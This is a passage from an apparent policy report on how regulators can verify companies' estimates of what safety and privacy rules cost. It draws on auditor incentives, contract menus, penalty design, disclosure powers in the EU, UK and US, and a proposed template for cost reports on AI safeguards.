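Others kept repeating the claims after the correction. In February 2022, five months after CEPS replied, an article from the World Economic Forum (2022) repeated that the law would add 17% to all AI spending. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the 40% fall in profits and described a business with €10 million in sales as the average small or medium-sized one. In Mueller's report, €10 million was the upper limit for a small business. A company with €2 million in sales and the same margin would earn €200,000, so a €400,000 bill would be twice its annual profit.

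The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so nobody can compare any of these forecasts with actual costs.

### Changing who pays the auditor

An independent check is less useful if the company being checked chooses and pays the auditor. AI companies' commitments to hire outside auditors might not solve this problem.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many industrial plants there must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Normally plants choose their own auditors and pay them, so an auditor who reports high pollution risks losing the customer.

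For two years, the researchers changed these arrangements for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers remeasured pollution at about a fifth of the places the auditors had checked, chosen at random. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new arrangements reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants under these arrangements also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

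The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, because the researchers assigned plants at random. It is weaker evidence of which change mattered most, because auditors in the new system faced all the changes at once. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get a smaller improvement.

Checking a cost estimate is also harder than checking a pollution reading. An engineer can return to a chimney and take another reading, but nobody can measure the revenue a company would have earned under different rules. The nearest equivalent is to give a second team the raw data or have it repeat the experiment. That can expose false or careless calculations, but a second team that answers the same badly chosen question will get the same misleading answer.

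### Letting companies choose a contract

Economists have also designed schemes in which a company reveals its costs through the contract it chooses. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) analyzes a regulator that sets a monopolist's price without knowing its costs. The regulator commits in advance to a price and a subsidy for each cost the company might report, set so that the company cannot gain by lying. The regulator has to let a low-cost company keep some extra profit, or the company would have no reason to admit that its costs are low. To limit that profit, the regulator makes the terms for high-cost companies less attractive than it would if it knew every company's costs.

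The same reasoning applies to a safeguard. Suppose a regulator will pay an AI company to install one that costs either $10 million or $30 million, and only the company knows which. If the regulator pays whatever the company says it needs, up to $30 million, a company whose cost is $10 million will ask for $30 million and keep the extra $20 million.

The regulator could instead offer $20 million for the full safeguard or $15 million for a half-strength version that costs half as much. A high-cost company will take the second offer and break even, because it would lose $10 million on the first. A low-cost company makes $10 million either way, so a slightly higher payment for the full safeguard will persuade it to choose that one. The regulator now overpays low-cost companies by about $10 million instead of $20 million, but high-cost companies install only half the protection.

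Whether this is a good deal depends on the value of the protection. If the full safeguard is worth $60 million to the public, the half-strength version is worth $40 million, and the two kinds of company are equally common, the two contracts bring an average net benefit of about $32.5 million. Paying every company $30 million for the full safeguard would bring a net benefit of $30 million.

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, used a menu of this kind when it set spending allowances for local electricity networks in 2004. The networks knew more than Ofgem about how much they needed to invest, and they could win a higher allowance by forecasting higher spending. Ofgem hired consultants to make their own forecast for each network, and the terms a network received depended on how its forecast compared with theirs. The table shows three of the options, with the consultants' forecast set at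 100.

| | Network forecasts 100 | Network forecasts 120 | Network forecasts 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed spending | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| Share of savings kept, or of overspending borne | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Fixed payment | +2.5 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Result if it spends 100 | **+4.5** | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −3.5 | **−2.4** | −3.4 |
| Result if it spends 140 | −11.5 | −8.4 | **−7.4** |

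A network that will need to spend 120 does best by forecasting 120. It then overspends its allowance by 10, bears 30% of that, and receives a fixed payment of 0.6, for a result of −3 + 0.6 = −2.4. If it forecasts 140, it overspends by only 5 and bears 20% of that, but it also loses a fixed 2.4, for a result of −1 − 2.4 = −3.4. If it forecasts 100, it overspends by 15, bears 40% of that, and receives a fixed payment of 2.5, for a result of −6 + 2.5 = −3.5. The honest forecast is also the best one in the other two rows.

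Even with the menu, a network gains if it can persuade the consultants to raise their forecast, because every allowance depends on that forecast. Ofgem dropped the menus from its later price controls.

An AI regulator could use a similar menu for the cost of running a filter, because the company's records would later show how much computing power the filter used. The menu would not work for lost revenue unless the regulator could measure the loss afterwards.

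### A penalty for overstating the cost

Where a later test is possible, a regulator can penalise companies whose estimates turn out to be too high. Suppose a company overstates the cost of a rule by *x* percentage points and gains *g* for each point, perhaps because the regulator weakens the rule. With probability *p*, a test reveals the true cost, and the company pays a penalty of *kx*², so doubling the overstatement quadruples the penalty. Its expected profit from exaggerating is

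gx − pkx².

An extra point of overstatement brings in *g* and adds 2*pkx* to the expected penalty. The company does best where the two are equal, which gives

x = g / (2pk).

Suppose each point is worth $2 million to the company, so *g* = 2, and the penalty is $1 million times the square of the overstatement, so *k* = 1.

| Chance of a test | Best overstatement | Penalty if tested |
|---|---|---|
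| 10% | 10 points | $100 million |
| 20% | 5 points | $25 million |
| 50% | 2 points | $4 million |
| 100% | 1 point | $1 million |

The company exaggerates a little even if a test is certain, because the penalty for a small overstatement is tiny. If the penalty were instead a fixed amount per point, then with a 10% chance of a test, any amount above $20 million per point would make every overstatement unprofitable. But a fixed penalty would also punish small honest errors much more harshly.

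Honest companies can also lose money under the squared penalty if the regulator penalises errors in both directions. Random error in the test does not change the most profitable overstatement, but it raises the expected penalty. If the test is run half the time and is typically off by 5 points, a truthful company should expect to pay 0.5 × 5², or $12.5 million. Some companies might then refuse to give an estimate, so a regulator would need to allow for the test's margin of error.

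The regulator can also reduce *g*, the company's gain from exaggerating, by relying less on the company's figure. If it averages that figure with a second estimate, each point of exaggeration raises the average by only half a point. If that halves *g*, it also halves the overstatement that is best for the company.

The rule fails if the company can influence the test. Suppose it can make the test show a cost *b* points above the true one, for instance by building a poor version of the safeguard. The penalty then depends on *x* − *b*, and the best overstatement becomes

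x = b + g / (2pk).

If the company has a 50% chance of being tested and can shift the result by 5 points, it will overstate the cost by 7 points instead of 2. Testing more often reduces only the original 2 points.

The test must also measure what the company was asked to estimate. Because of displacement, a company could honestly forecast that an industry-wide rule would cost it 20% of its revenue, while a test on 1% of its users shows a 50% loss of revenue from those users. A regulator that compared the two figures would penalise an accurate forecast.

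The test may also never happen if the company's estimate persuades the regulator to drop the rule. Suppose the regulator promises a 50% chance of a test once a rule takes effect, but the rule has only a 20% chance of being adopted. The chance of a test is then 10%, and the company's best overstatement rises from 2 points to 10. It rises further if a higher estimate makes adoption less likely, because exaggerating more then lowers the company's chance of being caught. A regulator can avoid this by running the test before it decides on the rule, or by committing to run it whatever it decides.

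## What regulators can order companies to disclose or test

Most laws that let regulators demand information from technology companies cover only existing records. These can include revenue, internal forecasts and the results of past experiments, but they seldom show what a company would have earned under a different rule. The UK is an exception because its competition authority can order companies to run new tests. The main AI rules in Europe and the United States require developers to disclose a lot about safety, but not what safety costs them.

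The table lists five kinds of power, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Example in force | What it can show about lost revenue | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | EU Digital Services Act, risk reports | Which safeguards a company adopted, rarely any amounts | Companies can remove confidential passages |
| Confidential request | US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Actual revenue and internal forecasts | Covers existing records, and outsiders can't check them |
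| Access for researchers | EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Independent estimates from prices and past tests | Research must concern risks to society |
| Independent audit | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Whether a company's claims match its records | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
| Compulsory experiment | UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, section 69 | A direct estimate for the users tested | Displacement, and the power serves competition policy only |

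### Published reports

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to do a yearly assessment of the risks they create, take proportionate measures against those risks and publish a report. The Act doesn't require them to say what a measure would cost, although cost affects whether the measure is proportionate.

The omission could matter in a current case. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), published on 3 December, says that Meta has done too little about scam advertisements and suggests measures such as verifying advertisers. Meta can now reply, and it might argue that verification costs too much. Its staff once estimated the loss at up to 4.8% of total revenue, but the public knows this only because someone leaked the documents.

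The Commission can demand the calculations behind that estimate. It would need them because the 4.8% is an upper limit for the whole world, while an EU decision would apply only in Europe. Meta might also recover some of the lost revenue by showing the blocked advertisements elsewhere, as it did after Taiwan's rule. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That is more than the upper estimate of one year's lost revenue, though the loss would recur every year.

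### Confidential requests

Section 6(b) lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to seven companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond and required a company official to swear to the answers.

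The order covers each product's monthly revenue and profit, with revenue broken down by source and by users' age group. Companies must also describe any link they have found between how much people use a product and how much money it makes. They must list the safeguards they considered or tested, say which they adopted, and explain why they rejected the others. These questions don't require companies to estimate how much revenue a safeguard would cost them, but a company that rejected a safeguard for financial reasons should have to say so.

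The FTC could also use the monthly figures to make its own estimate of what a restriction costs. For example, a company might restrict its chatbot for teenagers and see monthly revenue from them fall from $10 million to $7 million, while revenue from adults grows from $40 million to $44 million. If revenue from teenagers would otherwise have grown by 10%, as revenue from adults did, it would have reached $11 million, so the restriction cost $4 million, or 36%. But some teenagers may have claimed to be adults to avoid the restriction. If they account for $2 million of the adult revenue, revenue from actual adults grew by only 5%, to $42 million. At that rate, revenue from teenagers would have reached $10.5 million without the restriction. It was actually $9 million, so the loss was $1.5 million, or 14%. The restriction also protected fewer teenagers than it seemed to.

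The FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so outsiders can't repeat such a calculation. The process can also be slow, as when the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Section 6(b) covers reports and answers to questions, so it gives the FTC no clear power to order a new experiment.

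### Researchers and auditors

Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request unpublished data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. The detailed rules list advertising prices and test results for new features as examples. A research team could request results from Meta's past tests of a safety feature and check them for effects on advertising prices.

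The research must help people understand certain risks to society or evaluate measures to reduce those risks. A study of what a safeguard costs might qualify as an evaluation of it, but a study of revenue alone probably would not. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers must show that they can protect personal data, and they can't make the platform run a new test.

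The Act also requires a yearly audit of each large platform, at the platform's expense. Auditors check whether the platform has met its legal duties but do not measure what compliance costs. The platform chooses its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The Indian trial of pollution auditors reduced the same conflict by paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) appoint an expert to report on a large platform and make the platform pay. The CMA can also let the platform appoint the expert, but it must first approve the person and the fee.

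### Tests ordered by the UK regulator

The digital markets part of the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act came into force on 1 January 2025 (Green, White and colleagues, 2025, *A new legal dawn for Big Tech in the UK*). It lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) impose rules on companies with substantial and entrenched market power. To decide whether to impose them, the CMA can require companies to "vary their usual conduct" for some or all users, or to perform a specified test.

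The Act also lets the CMA order a company to collect or keep data that it would otherwise not have. An early enough order could have preserved the records that Google deleted from its 2019 cookie experiment. The CMA would not need to wait for a company to offer commitments, as Google did before the industry-wide test.

The power to demand information applies to any "person", not only to companies the CMA has singled out. In principle, the CMA could order several competitors to make the same change in the same month. Users and advertisers would then have fewer unrestricted companies to switch to, so the results would be closer to the market-wide effect than those from a test at one company. The test would still be imperfect, because companies are unlikely to rebuild their software for a change that lasts a month. The CMA would also need a good reason to disrupt so many businesses at once.

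The CMA can enter a company's premises to watch a test only if the company has failed to comply with an information notice or to help an appointed expert, and it can't use this power outside the UK. It can't demand communications protected by legal privilege, so it may be unable to get a cost estimate prepared for a court case, even if it can get the sales records behind the estimate. The CMA can use all these powers only for its work on digital markets, so a regulator responsible for AI safety would need its own law to get similar powers.

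Supervising a test also takes specialist staff. ING Bank, which monitored Google's commitments, brought in a technical firm to help it follow the flow of data, according to the CMA. Confidentiality agreements between companies can also keep a company's partners from responding to a regulator. When the CMA consulted Google's business partners, it had Google confirm that it would not use such agreements to stop them from responding.

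### Two experiments on American stock markets

A US court struck down a compulsory experiment because Congress had not clearly authorised it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, had successfully completed an earlier one.

The earlier experiment concerned short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. For decades, "price tests" had restricted short sales when a share's price was falling. In 2005, the SEC lifted the tests for about 1,000 of the 3,000 companies in a stock index. It ranked the shares by trading volume and chose every third one, which made the two groups similar without random assignment. The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006) explains that the experiment was meant to help the agency decide whether to remove or change the tests.

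Spatt, then the SEC's chief economist, reported in *Remarks Concerning the Pilot Analysis of Removing Pricing Restrictions on Short Sales* (2006) that short selling increased in the exempt shares, and that prices varied somewhat more within each day but not from one day to the next. Nine of the twelve outside experts at a public meeting supported removing the price restrictions, and the other three gave no direct opinion. The SEC abolished the restrictions in July 2007 (*Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1*, 2007).

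The SEC had published the trading data, so others could check its conclusion. After the market crash of 2008, the *Technical report on the SEC uptick repeal pilot* reanalysed the experiment and argued that the SEC had missed a significant effect. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2008), in *Unshackling Short Sellers*, found no evidence that abolishing the tests had destabilised prices in the summer of 2007.

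Boehmer and colleagues also found that short selling rose markedly after the tests ended, even in shares that had been exempt for two years. They suggest that exempting every share made it easier to use strategies involving many shares at once. The experiment covered only a third of the market, so it missed part of the effect of changing the rule for every share.

The second experiment was about stock exchange fees. On most exchanges, an investor who accepts a posted offer pays a fee of up to 0.3 cents a share, and the exchange passes most of it as a rebate to the investor who posted the offer. In December 2018, the SEC decided to cap the fee at 0.1 cents a share for 730 randomly chosen stocks and ban rebates for another 730, but the exchanges sued.

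The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the SEC's transaction fee experiment in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020). It held that Congress had not given the SEC power to impose costly requirements merely to find out whether there was a problem worth regulating. The SEC had taken no position on whether the fees did harm and had no rule planned. The court contrasted the experiment with one that Congress had ordered the SEC to run, on the minimum steps between share prices. One judge agreed with the result but thought the SEC could run experiments without specific permission if it explained the problem better, according to Sherry (2020) in *Court vacates SEC's NMS transaction fee pilot*.

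In 2024, the SEC imposed the 0.1-cent cap on all stocks priced at $1 or more. The exchanges sued again but lost in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025). The court said that the SEC could rely on economic theory and had no general duty to conduct its own studies. The SEC could therefore impose a market-wide limit that it had not been allowed to test on 730 stocks. By 2024, though, it had identified specific problems, had newer research, and needed a lower cap to fit a change in the minimum price steps.

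The cancelled experiment would have provided useful evidence on what a fee cap costs exchanges. The SEC estimated that most exchanges kept only about 0.02 cents a share after paying rebates. If the maximum fee were cut by two-thirds, from 0.3 cents to 0.1, an exchange charging the maximum could lower its rebate from 0.28 cents to 0.08 and lose nothing unless trading moved elsewhere. The SEC predicted, without evidence from the experiment, that trading would stay.

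The second experiment also gave the exchanges more reason to sue because it added new restrictions on companies, while the first suspended an existing one. An American agency that wants to test a safeguard should therefore identify the harm first, propose a rule and present the test as a trial of that rule. Having Congress order the experiment would be safer still.

### How much a company can charge for privacy

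Under "consent or pay", a company lets people use its service if they either agree to tracking or pay a fee. EU law requires consent to be freely given. In July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the EU's Court of Justice said that companies must offer people who refuse tracking an equivalent service without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The court didn't say how to calculate the fee.

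A company might argue that an appropriate fee would replace the revenue it loses. The table shows that fee for a user who brings in €6 a month with tracking, using loss estimates for publishers from earlier studies.

| Assumed loss without tracking | Monthly fee to replace it |
|---|---|
| 3.8% | €0.23 |
| 18% | €1.08 |
| 52% | €3.12 |
| 70% | €4.20 |

These figures are for a service that still shows advertisements. In November 2023, Meta instead began charging at least €10 a month for versions of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements, according to Fortune (2024). A company loses more revenue by removing all advertisements than by ending tracking, so even a perfect estimate of the value of tracking could justify only part of such a fee.

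The calculation is harder because advertisers may move their spending to other users. If one user refuses tracking, the company's revenue from her may fall from €6 to €1.80, but advertisers may spend €3 of the missing €4.20 on other users of the same platform. The company then loses only €1.20, so a fee of €4.20 would leave it better off. The people who choose to pay may also be wealthier than average and more valuable to advertisers, in which case a fee based on the average user would be too low.

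Regulators have largely avoided the calculation. In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent to targeted advertising if the only alternative is to pay. It said they should consider offering a free version with less intrusive advertising, and that any fee must not be so high that people feel forced to consent.

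The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its own guidance in January 2025, which says that lost revenue "seems unlikely to be useful" for judging a fee. It says much the same about the company's costs. The ICO's *Appropriate fee* mainly uses how much people value keeping their data out of personalised advertising. If they value it at €1 a month and the company loses €4.20, a €1 fee leaves the company €3.20 short.

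Many businesses objected that this amounted to price regulation. The ICO replied in its *Consent or pay summary of call for views* (2025) that it is "not a price-capping exercise" and that companies must show that people can choose freely. Only 36% of survey respondents found the idea of an appropriate fee helpful, the lowest share for any of the four factors the ICO proposed. The guidance is now under review because of a change in the law.

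Outsiders can check the ICO's measure more easily, because researchers can survey people or offer them real choices without needing the company's records. But it isn't simple to apply. The ICO acknowledges that the value people put on privacy varies with the person, the data and the company, and that what people say about privacy often doesn't match what they do.

Meta's fee also broke a separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had not offered a less personalised but equivalent alternative, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). Barczentewicz's *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* quotes the decision that compliance is not "conditional upon preserving the profits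 gatekeepers generated prior to its adoption".

The Act lets the Commission suspend a duty if exceptional circumstances beyond a company's control threaten the economic viability of its EU business. A company requesting a suspension would need to estimate its lost revenue, but even an accurate estimate of a 20% loss might not be enough if the business remained profitable.

Barczentewicz criticises the Commission for ignoring the effect on small advertisers. The losses Aridor and colleagues found among online shops after Apple's tracking prompt suggest he has a point. But he offers no estimate to support his claim that many small European businesses would fail.

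Meta added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024. BEUC, a European consumer group, says in *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026) that this option appeared late in the process and that Meta described it in unclear and non-neutral language. After the European Commission threatened further penalties, Meta agreed to offer users a choice from January 2026 between full personalisation and a version that uses less personal data. The Commission announced the agreement in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) and planned to seek evidence on the new choice's impact and uptake. BEUC has criticised the 2026 version as well.

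That evidence could include a good estimate of lost revenue. Meta could get one by randomly showing users one of two equally fair screens, for example with the options in a different order, and comparing average revenue between the screens. Comparing people who choose less personalisation with those who don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. If 10% of users choose less personalisation on the first screen and 30% on the second, and average monthly revenue per user is €5.80 and €5.40 respectively, the extra 20% of users account for the €0.40 difference. The loss is then €0.40 / 0.20, or €2 a month for each person whose choice the screen changed. This assumes that the order of the options affects revenue only through people's choices.

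### What AI rules require

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine companies that don't cooperate. The Commission can use these powers to check compliance or investigate serious risks, but the Act doesn't require developers to report what their safeguards cost.

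The Commission could still learn something about cost. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could compare that version with the public one to measure how much ability the safeguards remove, which outsiders usually can't do for closed models. They would still not know how many customers care about the difference.

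California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They can remove trade secrets from what they publish. The law doesn't require developers to estimate lost revenue, and it gives the state no power to order a commercial experiment.

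On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. None of these steps involves measuring what safety costs. The standards could also require companies to keep the records needed to estimate those costs later, such as records of refused requests, delayed launches and the computing power used by filters.

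A regulator could require a full cost report only from companies that ask for an exemption, a delay or a weaker rule on the grounds of cost. Requiring one from every developer would be wasteful, since many safeguards are cheap and uncontroversial.

### A usable cost report

The table sets out what such a report should contain, using a proposed rule that every AI developer must filter requests about biological weapons.

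| Part | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| Question | The exact filter and level of safety, whether rivals face the same rule, the period covered, and whether the loss is in revenue or profit |
| Baseline | A sales forecast without the filter, fixed before the test, with the company's past forecasts and how far off they were |
| Raw data | Records for each account, including refusals, spending, cancellations and computing used |
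| Plan registered in advance | The groups to compare, the length of the test, the main outcome and the smallest loss the test could detect |
| Independent rerun | Access for a team that the regulator chooses, with the company's code and a list of all related tests |
| Later check | A date for comparing the estimate with new evidence, and the consequences of a large error |

The company should write down the question first, because the question determines which experiment is useful. If the rule will bind every developer, a test at one company will probably show more customers leaving than the rule would cause. The report should therefore give that figure separately, with a range for how many would leave if every rival had the same filter. The control group should use another filter that is just as safe.

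The company should file its analysis plan with the regulator before it sees any results. It can change the analysis if it finds a mistake, but it must also report the original result. The independent team should then start from the raw data, as the CMA did with Google's cookie experiment, try other reasonable analysis choices and report the range of results.

Confidentiality doesn't have to prevent any of this. The company can replace customers' names with codes and let the team work on a secure computer that blocks copying. The public version of the report can leave out customers and dollar amounts, but it should include the question, the plan, the percentage loss and its margin of error. The regulator also needs the dollar amounts.

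The later check could happen one and two years after the rule begins. By then the company will know how much computing the filter uses and how many harmless requests it blocks, and the regulator can compare both with the report. Lost sales will still be an estimate, so the team should repeat the original test with the current model and filter where that is safe. The regulator should order the repeat test even if it drops the rule because of the report.
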